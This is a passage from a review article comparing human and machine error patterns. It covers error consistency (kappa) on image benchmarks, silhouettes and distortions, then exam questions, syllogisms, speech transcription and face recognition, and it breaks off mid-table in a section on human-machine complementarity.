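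Geirhos and colleagues tested five versions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with increasingly strong adversarial training. κ rose steadily with the strength of the training, from 0.178 to 0.240, even though accuracy fell from 0.545 to 0.501. This increase was bigger than the average gain from a larger dataset, and it required no extra data or layers.

CLIP's κ, the highest of the 52 models, is harder to explain. The size of its training set doesn't seem to be enough, because CLIP learned from 400 million images, but Noisy Student learned from 300 million and came 45th. To test whether CLIP benefited from better labels than ImageNet's, Geirhos and colleagues had CLIP relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the result, which brought no strong improvement on any of their measures. CLIP's way of matching pictures with text was not enough by itself either, because a ResNet-50 trained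 that way did poorly on most altered images. They concluded that the training method and the transformer design work in combination.

### What "partial success" meant

The title of the 2021 paper claims partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision. The accuracy gap had nearly closed, as the best models matched or beat people on most of the 17 image sets. The sets fell into two groups for κ.

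On twelve sets, including noise, low contrast, rotation and false colours, the best models were more accurate than people, and more accurate models did not have a higher κ. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), people were still more accurate, and a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly. Models such as CLIP and SWSL, a network trained on 940 million images, narrowed the gap to people considerably. On sketches, some models trained on large datasets were the first to have a higher κ with people than with standard networks.

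The five sets provide stronger evidence of convergence, but a model that is less accurate than people will usually gain some κ just by catching up. The twelve sets are more informative because models had already caught up on them. Models kept getting more accurate on those sets, but their errors did not become more like people's.

Geirhos and colleagues suspect that training pictures matter so much because they contain shortcuts, such as a texture that happens to go with a label, and that any flexible network will find the same ones. If so, two different networks trained on the same pictures should agree more than two copies of one design trained on different pictures. This held on all five sets they checked. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different convolutional network, but only 0.10 with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of paintings.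 On silhouettes the two values were close, at 0.71 and 0.67. If the shortcut explanation is right, training on a larger collection of ordinary photographs would make a network's errors more like people's only to the extent that the collection removes shortcuts people do not use.

### LAION-C and models that beat people

By 2025 the altered images of 2021 were more familiar to new models, because image collections from the web contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs. A model might score well only because its training data included the same distortion. *LAION-C* therefore used six distortions that almost never occur on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another covers it with small stickers, and a third makes alternate squares much lighter or darker in a checkerboard pattern.

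The study tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in the laboratory. People had 2.5 seconds to look at each image instead of the usual 200 milliseconds. They answered correctly 47.0% of the time on average, and the best person scored 55.2%. The best model, a large transformer called EVA-G, scored 67.5%. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, just below the best person.

Most of the models' lead came from three distortions. On the checkerboards, the best model got 98.6% right and the best person 63.4%. The stickers hid between 66% and 92% of the object, and *LAION-C* suggests that the models succeeded on these images by using what remained of the background. The best person was slightly ahead of the best model on mosaics and on "glitched" images, whose strips are shifted sideways.

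*LAION-C* gives two ranges for the models' κ with people, 0 to 0.4 in the main text and 0.15 to 0.45 in an appendix caption. The paper does not explain the difference, but in both ranges the most human-like models reached 0.4 or a little more. It notes that older models had about the same range on other images, and concludes that newer models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

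The data support that conclusion only weakly. Each image got only one human answer, so nobody can calculate how much people agree with one another on this test. If their agreement is similar to the 0.43 on the earlier benchmark, the best models here were already close to it. But the appendix describes comparing each model with a single list of all the human answers. If that list mixed mild and severe distortions, the pooling would have inflated κ.

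A large gap in accuracy also limits how high κ can be. On the checkerboards, the average person was right 53.1% of the time, so κ with the best model could not have exceeded 0.03, however much their errors overlapped. Some of the lowest κs may therefore result from models being much more accurate than people. *LAION-C* shows that models now beat people on distortions the models had probably never seen, and in at least one case they probably did so with cues that people did not use.

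### Silhouettes in 2026

The best evidence for human-like errors comes from *More Accurate, Less Human* (August 2026). It tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes that ten people had classified for the earlier studies. Twenty-three were commercial systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that answered in text. The rest were 15 image networks and seven vision-language models that anyone can download.

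People had averaged 71.9%, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Four of the 34 also matched or exceeded the human–human level of 0.489:

| Model | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 |

The other 30 stayed below that level, at a median of 78% of it. Accuracy was a poor guide to κ. In 37% of all pairs of models, the more accurate model had the lower κ. SigLIP, an image network trained with text, was right on 84% of the silhouettes, more than Opus 4.6. But its results correlated less closely with the share of people who recognised each silhouette (0.53, compared with 0.81 for Opus 4.6).

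Opus 4.6 had a κ of 0.589, which was closer to people than any previous model on the model-vs-human benchmark. When the study compared each of the ten people with the other nine, κ ranged from 0.313 to 0.616, so a rather typical person would get a score like Opus 4.6's.

With 80 images, the division between the four models and the rest could easily change. GPT-5.4 Pro passed the human–human level by 0.004, on the 74 silhouettes for which it gave a usable answer, and Gemini 3 Flash missed it by 0.007. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 includes 0.489, so the study calls the result parity. The highest of 45 noisy scores is also likely to be partly due to luck.

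The silhouettes and the ten people's answers have also been public for years, so some models may have been trained on them. It is not obvious whether this would raise or lower κ. A model that had memorised the correct labels would get more silhouettes right, including ones people miss, and its κ would fall. κ would rise only if a model had learned the people's individual mistakes, which seems less likely.

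The comparison with people also needs care. For each of the 15 image networks, the researchers used the other 80 silhouettes to train a simple classifier on the network's internal activity. ResNet-50 scored 74% with this help, compared with 54% without it on the full set in 2020. The commercial models had no such training, but they had no time limit for processing an image, while the people had seen it for only a fraction of a second.

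The success did not carry over to other tasks. In one, the model saw three objects and had to pick the odd one out. A model that always picked the object in the same position would match the usual human choice 39% of the time. Opus 4.6 matched it 40% of the time and GPT-5.4 39%. GPT-5.5 did best, at 56%. Model rankings on the study's four tasks correlated only loosely (0.15 to 0.62), so a model that groups silhouettes as people do may not sort objects or colours as they do.

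### Newer versions and larger versions

The study tested several versions of each company's models on the same images, so it also shows how the results changed from one release to the next.

| Versions, oldest first | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 0.83, 0.78, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.43, 0.59, 0.33, 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6, 5 | 0.69, 0.76, 0.83 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.32 |
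| GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 | 0.78, 0.81, 0.81, 0.78, 0.76 | 0.47, 0.43, 0.46, 0.54, 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 0.84, 0.79, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.48, 0.44 |
| Gemini Pro 2.5, 3.1 | 0.84, 0.82 | 0.37, 0.48 |

Error consistency with people shows no common trend across model families. The newest GPT and Gemini models scored higher than the oldest ones tested, while the newest Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet models scored lower. The fall from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 amounts to agreeing with the average person on only about seven fewer silhouettes out of 80, and differences half that size are too small to treat as changes.

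The effect of size is a little clearer. GPT-5 had a κ of 0.470, GPT-5 Mini 0.395 and GPT-5 Nano 0.292, and the order stays the same after correcting for accuracy. The increase was smaller across Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro, from 0.324 to 0.372. In the Claude 4.5 generation, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus all scored between 0.427 and 0.441. The companies do not disclose the models' sizes, so "larger" here means the more expensive product.

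Higher accuracy can easily look like a trend toward more human-like errors, as two versions of the small vision-language model SmolVLM, whose sizes are known, show. κ rose from 0.248 with 256 million parameters to 0.303 with two billion, but accuracy also rose, from 43% to 72%. The copied share was 0.33 for the smaller version and 0.30 for the larger, so the larger model's gain was almost entirely in accuracy.

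### A wider test of shape

A study by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University, published in *iScience* in September 2026, seems to contradict the silhouette results. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss newspaper report, the team compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture such as fur, and others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its outline.

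No network reproduced the human pattern across all of these conditions, and the networks did worse than people wherever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), a report by the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, adds that the finding matters for self-driving cars.

Most models beat people on silhouettes in August, but networks lost to people in September. The help that the image networks received in the August study probably explains part of the difference. The number of categories may also have contributed, since a vague outline is easier to name from 16 possibilities than from 48. The models differed too, because half of those in the August study were large commercial systems. The two results are compatible if ordinary image networks still recognise outlines poorly without special training but some of the largest models do not.

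The *iScience* comparison covered several kinds of information that people might use, while the August study used only filled outlines. But the *iScience* measure was coarser, because a network could match people's accuracy in every condition and still fail on different images than people did within each one.

People and networks can improve by similar amounts in accuracy but on different images. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* added shading and shadows to objects' outlines, which helped both. People improved mainly on objects seen from unusual angles, where the outline gives little idea of the object's solid shape, while networks improved most on familiar views. The networks also relied less on texture when shading was present, so tests that use only flat silhouettes may underestimate how much networks use shape.

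As with CLIP and adversarial training, a change in training can help networks catch up with people, here on three-dimensional shape. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, trained networks on sequences of views together with information about the viewer's movement. These networks were the first to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception.

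### The most human-like model possible

If κ depends on accuracy, there must be a highest κ for each accuracy. Wolff and colleagues worked it out for the model-vs-human benchmark, using the volunteers' actual answers. They imagined a model that could be right or wrong on any images they liked, and looked for the choice that agreed best with people:

1. Fix the number of images the model gets right in one condition.
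2. Score each image by how much a right answer there would raise the average κ with people.
3. Make the model right on the highest-scoring images and wrong on the rest.
4. Repeat for every possible number of right answers, and combine the results for all 46 conditions.

The score of image i in step 2 is

w_i = Σ_j (T_ij − q_j) / (p + q_j − 2p q_j)

where T_ij is 1 if person j got the image right and 0 otherwise, q_j is that person's accuracy, and p is the model's. If everyone is equally accurate, this simply ranks the images by how many people recognised them. (OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro derived the formula from a description of the problem, and the researchers checked it.)

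The highest possible κ on the whole benchmark is 0.674, for a model with an accuracy of 0.67. Above that accuracy, the highest possible κ falls smoothly, reaching 0 for a model that is always right. Wolff and colleagues call this curve a frontier, because a model on it can become more accurate only by agreeing less with people.

A model could reach 0.674, although people reach only 0.43 with one another, because each person's errors are partly luck. Suppose all people share a pattern of hard and easy images, and each person's results follow it on a fraction c of the images and are random on the rest. A model that reproduced the pattern exactly would have a κ of c with each person. Two people would have a κ of only c², because both people's results are partly random. With a human–human level of 0.43, c is about 0.66, close to the computed maximum. That maximum is also fitted to these particular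 volunteers, including their chance errors, so a real model would probably fall somewhat short of it.

On the silhouettes, where the human–human level was 0.489, a model that had captured everything people share would therefore score about 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.589, which made it as typical as a fairly typical person but still left it below 0.70. The human–human level is a useful milestone, but a model can pass it and still miss some of the errors people share.

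### Approaching people and then passing them

The frontier suggests a simple pattern in which weak models differ from people because they fail too often, better models come to resemble people as their accuracy rises, and the best models become less like them again. Near perfect accuracy, this last change is unavoidable because accuracy limits κ. If a person is right on 72% of the images, κ with a model that is right on 80% of them can be at most 0.78. The limit falls to 0.44 for a model that is right on 90%, 0.24 at 95%, and 0.05 at 99%.

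Wolff and colleagues go further, arguing that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not use, so its behaviour should generally diverge from ours long before its higher accuracy makes that unavoidable. Some of the benchmark data fit this claim. Models from OpenCLIP, a family of open-source versions of CLIP, tended to have their highest κ when they were as accurate as people. Only two of the 52 models from 2021 were more accurate than people, and both had a lower κ than CLIP. One of them, Noisy Student, had the lowest copied share of all 52. Its κ was 0.17, although its accuracy would have allowed about 0.69. Blurring the images made a CLIP model less accurate and its errors more like people's.

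The silhouettes offer a better test, since so many of the models there had passed people:

| Accuracy on silhouettes | Models | Average κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| Below people (under 71.9%) | 11 | 0.28 |
| 72% to 79% | 16 | 0.41 |
| 80% or more | 18 | 0.40 |

The rise is clear, but the fall is barely visible. The fall is clearer among the commercial models alone, where the average drops from 0.47 for the nine in the middle group to 0.41 for the twelve in the top group. Claude Sonnet fit this pattern exactly, with κ rising slightly as its accuracy passed people's and then dropping as accuracy rose further. GPT-5.4 Pro did not fit it, because it was the most accurate of all 45 models and still matched the human–human level.

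A model can be more accurate than the average person in two ways. It can recognise silhouettes that most people cannot, which makes its answers less like people's, or it can avoid the accidental mistakes that individuals make on silhouettes most people recognise, which does not. *More Accurate, Less Human* reports how often each model gave the ten people's most common answer, so we can tell which a model is doing. If a model is right more often than it gives that answer, it must be correcting people's typical mistakes, and if the reverse is true, it must be repeating them.

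Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 65 of the 80 silhouettes and gave the usual human answer on 55, so it was right on at least ten where the typical person was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was similar, with 66 right and 57 usual human answers. Opus 4.6 was right on 62 and gave the usual human answer on 65, so it made the typical human mistake more often than it gave the right answer where the typical person was wrong. The same was true of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, the other three models that reached the human–human level. All four were right more often than the average person but still made many of the mistakes that most people make.

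A model can therefore be more accurate than people and still make similar errors, at least when people's own accuracy is as low as 72%. It could beat an average person by seeing much as people do but without their occasional lapses. This can raise accuracy only so far, because eventually the only silhouettes left to improve on are those that most people get wrong.

It is unclear why Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differed, since they came from the same company one version apart. *More Accurate, Less Human* credits the training recipe, but companies keep their recipes secret and change many parts of them at once. To isolate scale, researchers would have to train one design at several sizes and on several amounts of data, then test every version on a thousand or more new images, with several people answering each. Testing many networks is already feasible. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in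 *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, gave an object-recognition task to 1,038 networks and 50 people. If scale itself makes errors more human, the copied share should rise with each larger version, even after the models have become more accurate than the people.

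## Comparing errors in language, reasoning, speech and faces

Researchers could compute error consistency (κ) for exam questions or recordings as well as for photographs, because it requires only a right-or-wrong result from each observer on each item. They rarely do, because they seldom have individual people's answers. The Korean exam board, for example, releases only the share of students who got each question wrong. Most comparisons outside vision therefore test whether the same questions are hard for people and models, or whether both choose the same wrong answers.

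### What changes when the items are questions

A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it usually picks its words partly at random. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) therefore describes a question's difficulty for a model as the model's expected success rate over repeated attempts. This gives researchers the graded measure that a typical image classifier lacks, but they still have to decide what counts as the model's answer. A model that is right on 60% of its attempts at a two-option question will fail 40% of the time if it is run once, but only about 15% of the time if researchers run it 25 times and take the majority answer. Many runs are better for identifying hard questions, though a single run is closer to what one person does and to what a user sees.

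People also differ far more in what they know than in whether they can recognise a dog. A question about drug doses may be hard for the public and easy for pharmacists, so a question's measured difficulty for humans depends on who took the test.

The questions may have been in a model's training data and, as with the silhouettes, memorised answers could make the model look less human. Researchers can check for this by using questions published after the training data ended. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used mathematics questions from Korea's national college entrance exam for 2014 to 2025. GPT-5's training data ended around September 2024, two months before students sat the 2025 exam, and its accuracy did not drop on that exam.

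Finally, tasks differ in how many wrong answers are possible. Each laboratory photograph had 15, while a multiple-choice question often has three. With only two options, two observers who both get a question wrong must have given the same wrong answer. A free written answer can be wrong in any number of ways, so someone has to decide which wrong answers count as the same.

### Choosing the wrong option that students choose

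Good multiple-choice questions have wrong options that reflect common misunderstandings. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option questions in six subject areas. At least 50 students had answered each question, and they were right 60.5% of the time on average. When Llama and Qwen models saw all four options together and answered wrongly, they chose the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the three wrong options.

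The study gives no human–human level, but its figures allow a rough estimate. They imply that for every 100 students who chose the most popular wrong option, about 65 chose the second most popular and 20 the third. So a student who got a question wrong would have chosen the most popular wrong option a little over half the time, about as often as the models did. The match is approximate because each model missed a different set of questions.

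This differs from the results for photographs, where Xu and colleagues found no model near the human–human level on their combined measure. One reason may be that exam writers choose options meant to mislead, so the questions themselves produce some of the agreement. The agreement also depended on showing the models all the options together, as students see them. When the models scored each option separately, the share fell to between 39% and 44%.

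The largest Qwen model made far fewer errors than the smallest, but its errors were slightly more typical of students. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, made 1,781 errors and chose the students' most popular wrong option in 52% of them. The largest, with 72 billion, made 435 errors and chose that option in 59%.

### Logic problems and belief

People reason better when the logical answer fits their beliefs, which psychologists call a content effect. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models do the same. They wrote new problems, so that the models could not have memorised them, and gave the same problems to people and to models such as Chinchilla,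 PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". People and models were both accurate, and content had little effect. The second task was to judge whether syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) were valid. People and models were both more accurate when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were not. On both tasks, people and models tended to get the same problems right, even among problems of the same type, so the effect of content alone does not explain the overlap.

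The third task was the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct way to test the rule is to turn over the D and the 7, because a D with no 3 behind it, or a 7 with a D behind it, would break the rule. Many people choose the D and the 3, the two cards the rule mentions. Most people do better with a familiar rule, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol, and the models did too.

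People and models found the same versions hard but made different mistakes on them, a difference that would not show up in κ. Models made the D-and-3 type of error less often than people, and more often chose a card like the F, which cannot break the rule. Lampinen and colleagues add that the models' particular errors depended somewhat on how the researchers scored the answers.

These models are now several generations old. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. They measured belief bias as accuracy where logic and belief agree minus accuracy where they conflict. The gap was as large as 47 percentage points in weaker models and under 2 points in the best four. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh concluded that models that reason better rely less on belief.

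The best models seem to have lost the bias, but much of the gap in the weaker ones has another cause. The study counted nonsense arguments ("All blargs are zimons...") as unbelievable. As a result, 58 of the 78 "conflict" arguments are valid, but only 18 of the 82 others are. A model that called every argument invalid, regardless of whether it was believable, would get 20 of the 78 right and 64 of the 82, a gap of 52 percentage points.

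The last column below shows the estimated gap each model would have had if belief had made no difference, based on how often it called valid and invalid arguments valid.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported gap | Gap without any belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59% | +47 | +43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | −14 | −25 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 73% | +28 | +30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96% | +8 | +4 |
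| Kimi K2 | 96% | +7.5 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | +0.9 | +0.5 |

Qwen3-Next Thinking is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its tendency to answer "invalid" explains all of its 28-point gap, even though the gap looks very humanlike. Several other models probably have a real bias of 4 to 11 points, which does not fall steadily as accuracy rises. Gemini 2.5 Flash has almost no bias because it makes almost no errors. That makes it a better reasoner than most people on these problems, but also less humanlike. The same trade-off applies to very accurate image models.

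### Whether people's hard questions are hard for models

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models fail mainly on questions that people find hard, which would help users know when to be careful. One of the co-authors summarises the work in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025). The team tested three families of models on five kinds of task, including arithmetic and geography. Larger and more heavily trained models were more accurate overall, but they still made errors on easy items while mastering harder ones. For example, Moros-Daval writes that newer models seem able to add 50-digit numbers but may get 3913 + 92 wrong. The larger and more heavily trained models also stopped declining to answer. Users had to check answers even to the easiest questions. The most advanced model mentioned in the summary is GPT-4, so these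 results are best treated as historical.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, took a wider range of models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, and treated 21 of them as a class of students. They estimated each question's difficulty for the class with the Rasch model, a standard tool in exam design:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The chance of a right answer is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when ability is one unit higher. When every model answers every question, ranking the questions by β is the same as ranking them by how many models got them wrong. Li and colleagues then compared this ranking with the questions' difficulty for real students.

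| Exam | Correlation with students' difficulty | Students' hardest third: solved by over 90% of models | Students' easiest third: failed by most models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70% | 0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 26% | 0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32% | 1.3% |

The correlations between models and students are low, but the other columns show that the difference is mostly in one direction. Models often solved questions that students got wrong, and as a group they almost never failed questions that students found easy. The correlation for the medical exam is low partly because over 90% of the models solved three quarters of its questions, which leaves little variation in difficulty to compare. The same problem arises when computing κ with an almost perfect observer.

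In the last column, a model's error on an easy question counts only if most of the other models also get that question wrong, so the column does not contradict Zhou and colleagues.

Exams are also designed to test people, so they may include few items that are easy for people but hard for machines. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such items in puzzles where the solver has to find words that fit certain spelling rules. More than 80% of people found words such as "data", "papa" and "loll", but the models missed them over 92% of the time. As with photographs, the choice of items can largely determine how unlike people a model appears.

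The Korean exam allows a closer comparison between reasoning models and students, because its 339 main questions come with error rates from hundreds of thousands of students. Park and colleagues tested models with and without reasoning. Students' error rates explained 27% of the question-to-question variation in the models' average accuracy without reasoning, and 18% with it. Some of that decline is unavoidable, since Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% of the questions right, which leaves about two errors to compare.

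Park and colleagues also found pairs of models that had nearly the same accuracy but failed in opposite ways. One model missed the questions that students found hard, while the other solved the hardest questions and missed easier ones. Longer reasoning sometimes caused the second kind of error by leading a model to abandon a correct answer. Averaging over many models hides these differences, so a buyer who cares about them has to test the particular model.

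The human data in this comparison have two weaknesses. Students could guess on the multiple-choice questions, whereas the researchers removed the answer options to stop models from guessing. In some years, students also took different exam papers depending on their track, so two questions with the same error rate may not be equally hard.

Some of the strongest evidence that reasoning models and people make the same errors comes from everyday stories. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight models the beginning and end of short stories and asked which of two explanations better connected them. About 30 people judged each of the 160 stories. After controlling for text length, the share of models that got a story right correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. People were right 82.5% of the time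 on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% on those it got wrong.

The second figure is slightly below the 50% that people would get by guessing. The same details may have misled both people and models, or the official answers may have been doubtful. Judging from the averages, R1 missed only about 17 stories, so a few bad labels could account for much of the effect, just as wrong labels can create shared errors on ImageNet. Rereading those stories would be an easy way to check.

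Results from other tasks vary a great deal:

- *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on deliberately confusing computer code. The accuracy of four reasoning models from task to task had correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 with people's. Models tuned for coding or for following instructions had correlations near zero.
- *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the pass rates of AI systems and students on a programming exam, although the AI systems did much better on some of the harder problems. The reported significance levels fit a set of only eight problems, so the true correlation could be a good deal lower.
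- *The Shared Word* (2026) used Dutch word puzzles, which models generally solved more often when more people had solved them. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had got wrong.

The strongest models may soon make too few errors for accuracy to be useful in this kind of comparison. Reasoning length is a possible substitute. In the Korean exam, models wrote about 100 more tokens (words or pieces of words) for each extra percentage point of students who got a question wrong. Arthur found that reasoning length also correlated with people's response times, at 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models after controlling for text length. Averaging over 25 runs raised one model's correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. But a model can reason longer on the questions that slow people down and still get different questions wrong, so reasoning length cannot replace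 a comparison of errors when there are enough errors to compare.

### Errors that follow the probability of the text

Some machine errors depend on how likely the right answer is as a piece of text, which exams do not vary on purpose. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, reasoned that models should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. When they asked GPT-4 to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if it was an unlikely one.

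They explain this with Bayes' rule. A model's preference for an answer depends on how well it fits the question, multiplied by how common it is in general. Suppose a model has to count 29 letters, and the evidence favours 29 over 30 by nine to one. If "30" is twenty times as common in text as "29", the model will still prefer 30, by twenty to nine. A model prefers a common answer to the right one only when it is unsure, so the effect should shrink as models get better at the task.

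OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model, was still affected by how common a task or piece of text was. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on o1. It was much more accurate than earlier models on many of them, but its accuracy at decoding a simple cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Even where o1 was almost always right, it sometimes used more tokens on rarer tasks. For example, it made acronyms from the first or second letters of words with almost equal accuracy, but used far more tokens for the rarer, second-letter version. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these percentages do not describe current ones.

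Neither paper tested people on the same items. People might also find an unlikely sentence harder to decode, because they too use expectations to fill gaps. These studies show what makes items hard for a model, but they don't show that people differ. The researchers predicted the pattern of errors from how the models are trained, which suggests that people can foresee some of a machine's errors.

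### Speech

Each spoken word can be transcribed correctly or incorrectly, so a transcript contains many small items. A transcriber can replace a word, leave it out or add one that nobody spoke. An added word has no matching item in the recording, so there is no natural way to include it when calculating κ.

In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), Andreas Stolcke and Jasha Droppo of Microsoft compared a speech recogniser with professional transcribers who had similar overall accuracy on the same telephone conversations. The most common errors of each type were largely the same for both. The main exception was that the recogniser confused "uh", which marks hesitation, with "uh-huh", which signals that the listener is following. People rarely did, presumably because the two have such different functions in conversation. In an informal test, people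 could hardly tell the recogniser's errors from the transcribers'.

This looks more human than most results for photographs, but the comparison is coarser. Short, common words are easy to mishear and appear often, so they would dominate any list of errors. Two transcribers could both often miss "and", but never in the same place. To measure error consistency, a researcher would have to align both transcripts with the correct one and compare them word by word.

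### Faces, and which people to use as the yardstick

People vary widely in how well they can tell faces apart. David Dobolyi and colleagues (2026) used this variation to test which people's judgments face-recognition algorithms most resemble. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports that nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test, and that the researchers compared people's judgments of how similar faces looked with those of six commercial and open-source systems. The algorithms agreed most with the people who scored highest on the test. Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, from a co-author's university, adds that the study used 329 photographs and that better recognisers matched the systems' judgments at least 15% more often.

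The study compared judgments of similarity rather than errors, so it gives no κ. It still shows that the same algorithm can agree more or less with people depending on the volunteers. The algorithms also differed from one another, and their agreement with people sometimes depended on whether the faces were Black or white.

The algorithms may agree more with the best recognisers because poor recognisers are less consistent, and not because the algorithms work as the best recognisers do. As with images, random answers lower κ even when everyone follows the same pattern. If everyone were equally accurate, and good recognisers followed the algorithm's pattern on 80% of trials and poor ones on 50%, the algorithm's κ would be 0.8 with the good recognisers and 0.5 with the poor ones. Two poor recognisers would have a κ of 0.25 with each other. If they agreed more than that, they would have to share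 habits that the algorithm lacks, so comparing poor recognisers with each other would help to separate the two explanations.

Error consistency also depends on the kind of error. A face matcher can make a false match, by declaring two people to be the same, or a missed match, by failing to match two pictures of one person. *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (2025) found that people rarely made false matches. The two kinds of error can occur only on different pairs of pictures, so a person who makes mostly one kind and a machine that makes mostly the other will share few errors, even if they find the same faces confusing. Researchers can avoid this problem by computing κ separately for pairs that show one person and pairs that show two.

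Face-recognition experts differ from one another, so comparing an algorithm with experts still requires choosing which experts to use. "Super-recognisers", who have exceptional natural ability, tend to decide quickly and lean towards answering "same person". Trained forensic examiners can be just as accurate, but they work slowly and don't lean towards that answer. An algorithm's errors might resemble those of one group but not the other.

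The choice of which people to compare a model with also arises in language and reasoning, where it gets less attention. The medical exam's difficulty scores came from medical students, and members of the public would probably have found many more of the questions hard. In the study by Lampinen and colleagues, most people did no better than chance on the card task, but the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance when the rule was realistic. A model that solves the realistic version looks superhuman compared with most participants, but fairly human compared with the slowest ones.

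Which people to test depends on the purpose of the comparison. A psychologist modeling ordinary reasoning needs to test ordinary people and give them an ordinary amount of time. A police force that wants to know whether its reviewers will catch an algorithm's false matches needs to test those reviewers on the pairs the algorithm flags. Dobolyi similarly argues that reviewers' own ability needs measuring, since an average person may be no better than the system they are checking.

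## What shared errors mean when people and machines check each other

A reviewer can catch a machine's mistake only on an item the reviewer gets right. The more errors the two share, the fewer the reviewer can catch, so human-like errors can be a drawback in a machine that people are supposed to check.

If two observers have the same accuracy a, they are both wrong on a share (1 − a)² + κa(1 − a) of the items. At 80% accuracy, this is 4% when κ is 0 and 10.4% when κ is 0.4, which is close to the human–human level on the model-vs-human benchmark. For 1,000 items:

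| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 704 |
| Only one right | 320 | 192 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 104 |

A low κ makes the pair more accurate only if whoever settles their disagreements picks the right answer more than half the time. If that person tosses a coin, the pair is right on 800 items whether κ is 0 or 0.4, no better than one member alone. If they pick the right answer three times out of four, the pair is right on 880 items when κ is 0 and 848 when κ is 0.4. If they pick it only one time in four, the pair is right on 720 and 752 items, respectively. Members who make different errors disagree more often, and each disagreement is a chance to either correct a mistake or abandon a right answer.

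### Knowing which one is right

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a precise version of this point. Suppose that a person and a machine always keep an answer they agree on. Their final answers are then more accurate than either member's if and only if two conditions hold:

- When the final answer follows the person against the machine, the person is usually right.
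- When it follows the machine against the person, the machine is usually right.

They applied this to seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a machine's answer and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated machine. In three of the seven, the final decisions were better than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the machine's answers. The table shows two of these three studies and one of the other four. Its last two columns were calculated from the published counts.

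| Study | Clinicians alone | Machine alone | Final decision | κ | Disagreements settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
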